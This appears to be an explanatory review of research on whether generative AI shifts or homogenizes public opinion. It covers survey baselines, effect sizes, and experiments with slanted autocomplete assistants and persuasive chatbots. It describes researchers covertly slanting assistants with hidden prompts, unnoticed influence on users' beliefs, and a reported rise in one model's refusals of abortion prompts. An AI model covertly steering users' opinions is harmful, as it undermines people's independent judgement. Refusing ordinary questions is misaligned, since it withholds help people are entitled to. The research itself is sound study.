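# Using archived surveys of values to detect shifts and homogenization of opinion caused by AI

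## Why a record from before AI is needed

Universities and polling companies have asked people about their moral and political views for decades, often in the same words, and archived the answers. Since late 2022, much of the public has started using generative AI, software such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that writes text on request. Experiments show that such software can change what its users say they believe, and some research finds that it makes people's writing more alike. To find out whether it has also shifted a whole country's opinions or made them more alike, researchers have to compare today's answers with answers from before the tools spread, and then account for everything else that happened in between.

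Every May, the American polling company Gallup asks a sample of Americans whether they personally believe that gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable or morally wrong. The share choosing "morally acceptable" fell from 69% in 2021 to 62% in 2026. The main drop was from 71% in May 2022 to 64% in May 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT about midway between those two surveys, on 30 November 2022, so one might ask whether chatbots contributed to the drop.

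The timing of the seven-point drop is weaker evidence of AI's influence than it looks. In 2023 only 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). If the drop had come from those users alone, about two in five of them would have had to stop answering "acceptable" within months. By 2025 the share who had used ChatGPT had risen to 34%, yet Gallup's figure stayed at 64% from 2023 through 2025. Party affiliation looks like a more promising explanation. In 2022, 56% of Republicans called same-sex relations acceptable, the highest share Gallup had recorded among them. By 2024 that share was back to half or less, and the gap between the parties matched the widest on record. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, according to Gay Express' *Survey Shows Decline In Support For LGBTQ+ Rights In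 The United States* (2026), which relays Gallup's breakdown.

The real change may also be smaller than the difference between the two end points. Gallup puts the margin of error at five points for each reading, so the margin for the difference between two readings is about seven, as large as the fall itself. The 2019 reading was 63%, so a comparison starting there would find a change of one point. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole fall to chance, because three readings between 66% and 71% were followed by four in a row between 62% and 64%. But Gallup's percentages can't show whether chatbots sped up the Republican turn, slowed it, or had no effect.

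### What experiments and surveys each leave out

An experiment can establish whether an AI system changes its participants' opinions. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups, have one group write or talk with an AI system that favours one side, and then compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment was random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the AI. The experiment does not measure how many people outside the study encounter such a system, how often and on which topics they do, how long the effect lasts, or what other influences push them the other way.

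*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI from 2019 to 2024. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine were surveys or experiments that the paper classes as one-off laboratory work on narrow topics. Researchers have run many more experiments since. These give a better estimate of how AI can affect a participant, but they do not estimate how it has affected a country. An experiment has to isolate one piece of content as the cause of a belief, whereas outside the laboratory people form beliefs from many sources, through repeated exposure, and build on what they already thought.

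A national survey has the opposite problem. Its sample represents the country, including all the sources and arguments people encounter there, but nobody assigned AI use at random, so a change in the average doesn't reveal its cause. Lai and colleagues argue that such changes are hard to trace to generative AI because people add it to processes that are already complicated, and few of those processes were understood well enough beforehand for anyone to notice an early change. Jackson, in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, adds that the change may come as a series of small shifts, each hard to notice and hard to attribute to AI. A sudden jump like the one in Gallup's series leads people to look for a cause, but they might never ask what caused a drift of half a point a year.

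### The terms

A *baseline* is a dated record of a population's answers from before most people used generative AI. Researchers can compare later answers with it to look for two kinds of change. A *shift* is a change in the average answer. *Homogenization* is a fall in how much people's answers, or their writings, differ from one another. Either can occur without the other. In an invented example, 100 people rate how acceptable it is to read a partner's messages without asking, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). In each of two possible later surveys, A and B, 100 people answer the same question.

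| Answer | Baseline | Later survey A | Later survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never) | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 35 | 35 | 55 |
| 4 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| 5 (always) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Average | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.75 |

The standard deviation is, roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average. In survey A, the average has risen and the standard deviation is unchanged, so opinion has shifted without homogenizing. In survey B, people have moved from the ends of the scale to the middle, but the average has stayed at 2.8. An analyst who looked only at the average would report no change.

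Gallup's question could not reveal a change like the one in survey B. When a question has only two answers, the percentage choosing one of them determines the spread of opinion, which is greatest at an even split and shrinks towards 0% or 100%. The fall from 69% to 62% therefore also means slightly more disagreement. To look for homogenization, researchers need questions with graded answers, or many questions whose answers they can compare.

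*Effect size*, written *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. It lets researchers compare a shift on a seven-point scale in an experiment with one on a five-point scale in a survey. For survey A, *d* is (3.2 − 2.8) / 1.17, or about 0.34. If AI changes both the average and the spread of answers, *d* depends on which standard deviation is used. Had the average risen by the same 0.4 while the answers bunched as in survey B, dividing by the later standard deviation of 0.75 would give 0.53, a larger effect for the same change in the average. Dividing by the baseline standard deviation avoids this.

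Surveys that follow opinion over time come in two designs. In a *repeated cross-section*, researchers ask a fresh sample of people the same questions in each round. Gallup's series uses this design, as does the core of the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. In a *panel*, researchers question the same people more than once. If the share of people who hold a view falls by seven points, seven people in a hundred may have abandoned it, or thirty may have abandoned it while twenty-three adopted it, or nobody may have changed their mind while older people died and younger people with other views took their place. A repeated cross-section gives the same total in all of these cases, whereas a panel shows which individuals changed their minds.

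The last term is the *counterfactual*, an estimate of what the answers would have been had AI tools not spread. Researchers build it partly from the baseline, which is a record of past answers, but it also depends on assumptions about how opinion would have changed since. Gallup's "acceptable" share rose from 63% in 2015 to 69% in 2021, about a point a year. A researcher who assumes that pace would have continued expects 74% in 2026 and has to explain why the actual figure is twelve points lower, at 62%. One who assumes opinion would have stayed at its 2021 level has to explain a drop of seven points, and one who thinks Republicans would have become less accepting anyway may have nothing to explain. All three need the archived answers to make their estimates, but those answers alone can't show which estimate is right.

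### Why the baseline needs a date

ChatGPT took years to spread after its release. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, collects the weekly user counts that OpenAI has disclosed since the release. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026. The table shows these counts alongside Pew's surveys of American adults.

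| Year | ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | US adults who ever used ChatGPT | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million (November) | 18% | 33% | 4% |
| 2024 | 200 million (August), 300 million (December) | 23% | 43% | 6% |
| 2025 | 400 million (February), 500 million (March), about 700 million (July), 800 million (October) | 34% | 58% | 10% |
| 2026 | over 900 million (February), 1.2 billion (September) | 44% | 61% | 19% |

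The user counts come from the company itself. Pew changed its question in 2026 to ask about other chatbots as well, so the latest increase in its series is less certain than the earlier ones. ChatGPT is also only one product, and Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the share using any chatbot rose from a third in 2024 to about half. Use grew at a similar pace in Britain. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 40% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind these chatbots, and a 2026 survey in which 58% had.

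No single date therefore separates the period before AI from the period after it. If the earlier period lasts until most people in a group have used the tools, it ended for Americans under 30 between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys and for those aged 30 to 49 a year later, and it had not ended for those over 65 by February 2026. Use also varies with income. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which tracks households' web browsing, finds that those with incomes above $200,000 a year were substantially more likely to have used ChatGPT. A 2024 survey can therefore be an acceptable baseline for retired people but a doubtful one for students. Records from before 30 November 2022 are the safest because no respondent had used ChatGPT, although a few people already had access to earlier writing tools built on language models.

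Counting users also understates how many people AI reaches. *Exposure* means how much AI output reaches a person, directly through use or indirectly through other people and institutions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) notes that people now also encounter AI in summaries shown by search engines and messaging apps, without choosing to use a chatbot. A survey respondent who has never used ChatGPT may have read such a summary and an email that a chatbot drafted for a colleague. As indirect exposure grows, it becomes harder to find a present-day comparison group that AI has not reached, which means that much of the comparison has to come from past surveys.

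Researchers cannot go back and collect a record from before AI. A pollster can ask people in 2026 what they thought in 2021, but they will answer from their memories and opinions in 2026. Some subjects have earlier records because somebody had a practical reason to keep them. Victims reported online fraud, and the sums they lost, before generative AI existed, so Lai and colleagues can describe a workable comparison for fraud. Public sentiment is harder to compare. For an attitude such as distrust, they want the baseline to cover both how common it was and which sources it rested on, though few archives record the sources. Researchers could then see whether the sources changed along with the attitude.

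Researchers also need a record of the supposed cause, the chatbots' answers. Metaxa and Engler (2026) observe in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers cannot find out what a chatbot would have answered last year to a question that nobody asked it then. Companies change their models and the standing instructions behind them, sometimes without notice, and many answers disappear when the user closes the page. Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, sends the same queries on hundreds of topics every week and stores the replies. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, their measurements indicated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, refused prompts about abortion more often. A week later the rate was back to normal. An annual poll on the morality of abortion is too infrequent to capture such a short episode.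 Without a log of the chatbots' answers, an analyst who found a shift in that poll could not tell which way those answers had leaned at the time.

### The chain of inference

Lai and colleagues drew four questions from a workshop of sixteen investigators and researchers: how to detect AI-made content, what the baseline is, whether the system under study is sprawling or controlled, and what else affects it. A country's moral opinion is among the most sprawling systems. A survey researcher needs some measure of respondents' exposure to AI-made content, rather than a way to identify every AI-written sentence they have read. With that substitution, an argument that uses an archived survey to show an effect of AI has five steps, and it fails if any of them fails.

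1. *Individual effect.* AI use moves a person's answer by a known amount, and the movement lasts long enough for a survey to catch it.
2. *Expected population signal.* The individual effect, together with the share of people exposed and the direction in which AI pushes each of them, predicts how far the national average or spread should have moved. If an effect of *d* = 0.2 reached 44% of adults, never faded and always pointed the same way, the average would move by about 0.09 standard deviations. Opposing pushes and fading would shrink that.
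3. *Trustworthy series.* The same question, put in the same manner to comparable samples, runs from before the tools spread to well after, so that a change in the numbers is a change in opinion.
4. *Ordinary change removed.* Generations replace one another, parties turn, and events intervene. Researchers estimate how much of the movement these would have produced anyway, and keep only the remainder.
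5. *Link to AI use.* The remainder is larger where exposure was heavier or came earlier, and it runs in the direction that the assistants favoured. In Gallup's case, that would mean finding that Republicans who use chatbots turned further than otherwise similar Republicans who do not.

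## Writing assistants that favour one side

The first of those five steps, that using AI changes a person's answer, has the best evidence because researchers can test it experimentally. Most of the experiments use an *opinionated assistant*, an AI writing tool or chatbot whose output favours one side of an issue, by design or through training. People who debate a chatbot can see that it is arguing a case. It is less obvious that an autocomplete tool could change their minds, because it only offers to finish their sentences.

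### The social media experiment

Earlier studies had found that a biased autocomplete tool could alter what people wrote in restaurant and film reviews. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a tool could also change what its users think about a public issue. They recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and required them to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 had an assistant that suggested text arguing that social media is good, and 491 had one that suggested text arguing that it is bad.

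The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT. When a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the software sent their text to the model and showed a continuation in grey, letter by letter, which the participant could accept word by word with the tab key. To give the model an opinion, the researchers put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, asking for an explanation of why social media is good (or bad) for society. The model's continuations still agreed with participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, raters judged that 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

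A separate group of 500 people then labelled the posts sentence by sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These ratios come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than percentages. If these are odds ratios, the first means a rise from 28% of sentences to about 44%.

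Haste seems to explain only part of the assistant's effect. Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so they had a reason to accept suggestions just to finish sooner. Some probably did, since the assistant had more effect on posts written in under 160 seconds than on slower ones. But on average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. In the remaining quarter or so, they typically typed the opening words and accepted the rest. About one participant in four accepted nothing. Even those who spent four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side by *d* = 0.34, compared with 0.5 across all participants.

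For opinion surveys, the questionnaire that participants answered after writing matters more than their posts. In the control group, 35% answered that social media is good for society and 33% that it is not. Among people who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% answered that it is good, a shift of *d* = 0.22. The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by *d* = 0.19. The effect on stated opinion was less than half the effect on what people wrote. Because the two shifts are opposite and nearly equal, if half a country used one assistant and half the other, the national average would hardly move, but the two halves would end up about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

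Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's, and 30% of those whose views it contradicted, disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. About a third of the people who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who didn't, thought that it had inspired or changed their argument. Pollsters therefore can't rely on people to report whether AI has influenced them. They would have to measure how much people use AI and compare the opinions of those who use it more with those who use it less.

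The researchers did not ask for opinions before the writing task, because people who commit themselves to a view may then stick to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand. Random assignment should have given the groups the same starting opinions on average, but a few minutes of writing with the assistants shifted participants' recollections of those opinions by 14% of a standard deviation. This is another reason to prefer archived answers to remembered ones.

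### More issues, and a measured starting point

That experiment covered one topic, which the researchers chose because many people had mixed feelings about it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues extended the work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The researchers preregistered both, putting their plans on record before collecting the data.

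In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others received pro-testing autocomplete suggestions, about 24 words long, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. All participants then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), on the psychology news site PsyPost, is the fullest press account of the experiment.

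People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the scale as running from 1 for "no" through 3 for "not sure" to 5 for "yes". The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete tool.

Roughly 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This is surprising because, in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted nothing probably included many opponents of testing. If they still ended up closer to the assistant's position than the control group did, the effect on them can't have been trivial.

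The second experiment recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote anything, so the researchers could compare each person's later answer with the earlier one. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In one example from Science News, the participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Attitudes moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. This design is stronger than asking people to remember their earlier opinions, and it extends the finding to subjects on which many Americans presumably already had opinions.

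Most of the shift probably didn't come from participants deliberately telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since both teams took precautions against this. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the key question straight after the writing task, and when they later asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The later experiments included unrelated questions for the same purpose. A wish to appear consistent is harder to rule out. Someone with no idea what the study is testing may still want their survey answer to match the essay they have just handed in, and might give a pollster a different answer a month later. These experiments measured attitudes in the same session as the writing, so they can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary wish to be consistent. Evidence on how long AI's effects last has to come from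 other studies.

The participants in the 2023 experiment were not representative of American adults. Six in ten leaned liberal, and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. The comparison between groups is sound for these people, but applying the effect size of *d* = 0.2 to all American adults assumes that retired people and people without degrees respond about as much as Prolific's volunteers do.

### How a suggestion gets into the text

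If people who accept none of an assistant's suggestions are also influenced, the influence can't depend on accepting them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens between the appearance of a suggestion and the finished text. The researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States and Britain who had just written about social media with a favourable or critical assistant. Each watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking whenever a suggestion appeared. The researchers then looked for signs of the same behaviour in logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. This analysis examines that experiment's participants more closely, so it is not an independent replication.

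Judging by the interviews, when a suggestion appears while people are pausing to think, they stop looking for their own next point and consider whether they agree with it. It takes little for them to agree. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". After accepting a sentence, people adapt it to their own style and add examples from their own lives, but usually keep the idea. They feel in control throughout because they can reject or edit anything, although they don't control which ideas the assistant offers.

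The logs fit this description. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared to the control group and estimated that ordinary pauses account for 72 of those seconds. People probably spent the remaining 40 or so reading and judging the assistant's text.

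Bhat and colleagues also sorted the suggestions and the essays into twenty topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connections. This let them check whether people wrote more about the topics that appeared in the suggestions, both in the whole essay and in the part they had typed themselves.

| Relation between suggestions and writing | Whole essay | Text the participant typed |
|---|---|---|
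| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Odds of mentioning a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 4.0 times higher | 1.7 times higher |
| Share of the variation in topic frequency that suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |

The right-hand column might explain how the assistant can affect people who accept none of its suggestions. For example, they read a suggestion about loneliness, reject it, and write their own sentence on the same topic. Some interviewees did this even when they disagreed with the assistant, using its topic to argue the opposite.

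These figures overstate the evidence for cause and effect, though, because the assistant continued whatever the participant had already typed. Someone who starts a sentence about lonely teenagers will get a suggestion about lonely teenagers, and the two will match even if the suggestion changed nothing. The paper calls the work "not strictly causal". Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Participants with the critical assistant gave more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and those with the favourable assistant gave more to global connections and to friends and family. These differences are good evidence that the assistants influenced what participants wrote.

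### Why writing might change an opinion

The suggestions may influence people partly by presenting arguments they had not considered. One of Bhat's interviewees said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. But a list of the same arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions did. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier preprint of the 2026 experiments, reports that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. Some doubt remains because participants read the list only once, before writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and may have held their attention better.

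Jakesch and colleagues add that people persuaded by arguments should change their minds gradually, but the posts in their experiment leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence to the last. This seems a weaker test, because the assistant could suggest an argument within seconds of the writer's first pause.

Alternatively, people may defer to an assistant that sounds like an expert. When it supported their opinion, 84% agreed that it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and when it contradicted them, only 15% disagreed. One interviewee inferred from the vocabulary that whoever wrote the text had researched the subject, and after four sentences began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. However, the software presented the assistant as a tool without a personality, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. All this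 evidence concerns how people saw the assistant. A more direct test would vary how authoritative it appears while keeping the suggestions identical.

The third possible explanation is *self-perception*, a theory that the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972. People who lack a firm attitude may infer one from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Someone who has just written four sentences against social media, for example, may conclude that they oppose it. This would explain why writing with the assistant had more effect than reading a list, and why so few people felt persuaded. Jakesch and colleagues also point to the strong influence on participants who accepted many suggestions, but this is poor evidence for the theory because those participants tended to agree with the assistant already.

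Self-perception does not easily explain the results for people who accepted no suggestions, since they had none of the assistant's sentences from which to infer their opinions. Perhaps they inferred them from sentences they had typed themselves on the assistant's topics. This could be checked, because people who took up a suggested topic to argue against the assistant should then have moved away from its position, while those who wrote about the topic sympathetically should have moved closer.

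Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to single out one mechanism, and named two other ways writing could shape attitudes. In *cognitive dissonance*, people consciously adjust the opinion they report to agree with what they wrote. In *biased scanning*, the assistant's points come to mind more easily when people answer the survey question. The difference matters for national surveys because they reach people at arbitrary times rather than right after they finish an essay. An answer that depends on which points are fresh in memory will probably drift back as other points return, whereas an opinion that someone has come to regard as their own is more likely to last until the survey.

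### Why warnings fail

Most participants had failed to notice the bias, so the researchers expected that telling them about it would help. Similar warnings had had some success against misinformation. In the second of the 2026 experiments, they warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes co-author Mor Naaman as saying that "nothing helped".

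Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning has to appear during the writing itself. A British study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Participants wrote a paragraph of political opinion, then edited an AI-generated version until it reflected their view. In one experiment with 669 writers, most had to acknowledge a notice about the AI's effects before editing the text, and again before choosing between the two versions. Some notices said that AI tends to make a writer's political opinions seem more extreme, which most writers had said they did not want. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. The study did not measure whether the writers' attitudes changed, but on the self-perception account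 the writing shifts the attitude, so a general warning that has little effect on the writing may not prevent that shift.

Knowing that an assistant favours one side also doesn't let people identify which of their own thoughts came from it, so growing public awareness of AI bias gives survey researchers no reason to expect a smaller effect. Respondents who distrust chatbots but write with them every day still count as exposed.

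### Assistants without a built-in slant

The most serious objection to using these results to predict a national shift is that Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistants strongly one-sided. They wanted to know what was possible, and they acknowledge that most assistants in actual use will have less definite opinions. They also argue that a single session may understate the effect of a weak slant, because people use the same tool repeatedly. That is plausible, but a one-session experiment can't show whether the effects add up.

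Studies of ordinary assistants find changes in writing that are not all in the same direction. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 British adults wrote about political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced another version with no instruction to favour either side. The writers edited that version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers who did not know which version was which then rated the writers on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the same people as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident with AI than without it.

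*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) instead found a shift towards neutrality. Participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and a language model classified each essay's position. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on an AI system than among those who wrote without one. The two results may be compatible. The British writers had given the AI their own rating, notes or draft, so it had a position to sharpen, but a model that writes most of an essay with less guidance may default to weighing both sides.

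Neither study measured what the writers believed afterwards. But if their opinions followed their writing, as in the experiments with slanted assistants, ordinary writing tools could change how far apart people's answers are while barely moving the national average. The spread would increase if the tools sharpened opinions on both sides, and decrease if they tended to produce neutral essays.

Indirect exposure to AI, through reading other people's AI-assisted writing, can also shift opinions. In a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. The AI versions shifted readers' ratings 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human versions did. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs in which the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant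 where the AI had changed this little.

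## Conversations with chatbots and how long their effects last

A biased writing assistant can change the opinion someone gives a few minutes later, but a survey may not reach that person for months. Experiments with chatbots give a better idea of how much of an effect remains by then, because some researchers questioned their participants again after two weeks, a month or most of a year. These experiments also cover more uses of AI, from reading a factual summary to debating a system instructed to change the participant's mind. However, the longest follow-ups come from experiments with the chatbots that tried hardest to persuade. For everyday uses, there is almost no evidence about what happens after the first half hour.

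### Reading a factual summary

A chatbot's answer to a question about a historical event emphasises some facts over others, even when nobody has asked for an opinion. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this affects readers. Its 1,912 participants matched the American population on several demographic measures. They all read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and about a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the first departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for a plain account, a liberal one or a conservative one. All the summaries were factually accurate.

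Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the plain AI summaries 3.57, a difference of *d* = 0.14. Readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67 (*d* = 0.28), and readers of the conservative ones 3.36 (*d* = 0.13 in the other direction). A plain request therefore had about half the effect of a request for a liberal slant. Many people who now ask a chatbot about history would otherwise have looked at Wikipedia, so the experiment estimates how that switch affects their opinions.

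The evidence that the plain summaries had an effect is thin, though. When the researchers looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, those summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured there being no effect in each. Since an effect in the whole sample must come from at least one group, either the groups were too small to reveal a small effect or part of the overall difference was due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the deliberately liberal summaries, which shifted all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative ones significantly shifted only conservatives.

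The researchers chose events that few people know about. In an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect, and that they probably would have found none with famous events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Participants presumably already had some opinions about strikes in general, though these may have been less fixed than their opinions about those attacks, so the experiment has some bearing on familiar survey questions.

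Participants answered right after reading, and the researchers report no later measurement. An effect of a tenth of a point from one page about a forgotten strike would probably be undetectable months later. Karell suggested that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but this remains untested. GPT-4o also tended to produce liberal-leaning summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, so someone who asks it about history every week might receive many small pushes in the same direction.

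### Thinking through a dilemma

A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just written, so it has more chances to influence someone than a fixed text does. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with chatbots that had no side to argue. Each of 200 American adults read three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, the poster has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that both partners like. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then answered a questionnaire about their own values.

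The questionnaire is based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Participants read descriptions of people with particular priorities and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their ratings, to correct for some people rating everything higher than others do. They then combined the adjusted ratings into a score for the weight a person gives to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social values, such as tradition and concern for others.

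AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it for up to ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told the models to help participants reason but not to recommend anything, and the instructions named no values. A fourth group of 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the dilemma's considerations and could not reply to it.

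Compared with the readers, all three conversation groups moved towards personal values, by *d* = 0.51 with ChatGPT, 0.46 with Claude and 0.37 with Gemini. Most of this shift was in *self-enhancement*, the part of the questionnaire that covers achievement and power. Participants did not report much less concern for others. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so part of the shift may have come from spending more time on the dilemma rather than from what the chatbot wrote.

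Participants then spent about six minutes on the third dilemma without AI. Afterwards, the conversation groups differed from the readers by between −0.06 and 0.08 scale points, down from between 0.31 and 0.43, and none of the differences was significant. However, the conversation groups had not fully returned to their starting scores. About a third of the narrowing came from the readers' own scores drifting towards personal values. Groups of 50 are also too small to rule out a remaining shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

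Even so, these results give no reason to think that an interviewer calling months later would find a difference. A short-lived effect could still show up in an online survey if some respondents had used a chatbot just before answering. If one respondent in twenty had done so, a shift of *d* = 0.45 among them would move the average by about 0.02 standard deviations.

Rahman and colleagues also tested for homogenization. The questionnaire gives each person four scores, for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and concern for others. They measured how far each participant's scores lay from the average of the others in the same group. Right after the conversation, this distance had not changed significantly more in the conversation groups than among the readers. After the third dilemma, it had fallen by 8% to 22% in the conversation groups and risen by 11.5% among the readers. The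 difference from the readers was significant for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude.

This contraction reflects participants becoming more alike in how strongly they put some values above others, but not detectably in which values they put first. The researchers call the former the magnitude of a person's value profile and the latter its direction. When they pooled the three conversation groups and compared them with the readers, the spread in magnitude had contracted by 39% of its starting level. The figure for direction was 5%, well within what chance could produce. The test for direction was weak, because the smallest change in angular spread it could reliably detect was about 23 degrees.

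The advice that participants wrote did not become more alike either. Each person's advice resembled their own conversation more than it resembled someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. People had therefore picked up words and ideas from the chatbot, but different ones, because their conversations differed.

The researchers' robustness checks in the appendix mostly supported the contraction. It remained significant under five other definitions of spread, and no single participant accounted for it. They also shuffled the group labels at random thousands of times to estimate the difference chance alone would produce. The contraction remained significant in this test for ChatGPT and Gemini, but again not for Claude. It is therefore probably not an artifact of the calculation, but its timing is hard to explain because it appeared only after the shift in the average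 had faded. About half of it came from the readers becoming more varied. Until someone replicates the finding, it is a reason to measure spread as well as averages, but only weak evidence that chatbots homogenize values.

### Arguing for a moral judgement

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that five minutes of conversation with a chatbot altered moral judgements for at least two weeks. Unlike the chatbots in the previous two experiments, this one was meant to change people's minds. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and aged 23 on average, rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

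After rating four of the scenarios, participants discussed them with a chatbot that ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. After rating the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each scenario again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated all eight once more 14 to 16 days later.

The chatbot was instructed to argue for leniency if a participant had first rated a scenario above 5, for strictness if below 5, and in a random direction if exactly 5. Ratings that began high fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that began low rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, although only 26 of the returning participants had given low ratings. Average ratings in the neutral conversations changed little, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Participants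 rated the two chatbots as about equally convincing, which again suggests that people don't notice this kind of influence.

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones. Their effect sizes, some above *d* = 2, also look larger than they would in a survey. Sorting the ratings into high and low sets inflates *d* because it leaves little variation within each set. In the pilot study, where 42 people rated the scenarios, answers to a single scenario had an average standard deviation of about 2.4. Dividing the immediate shifts by that figure gives roughly 0.2 towards leniency and 0.5 towards strictness.

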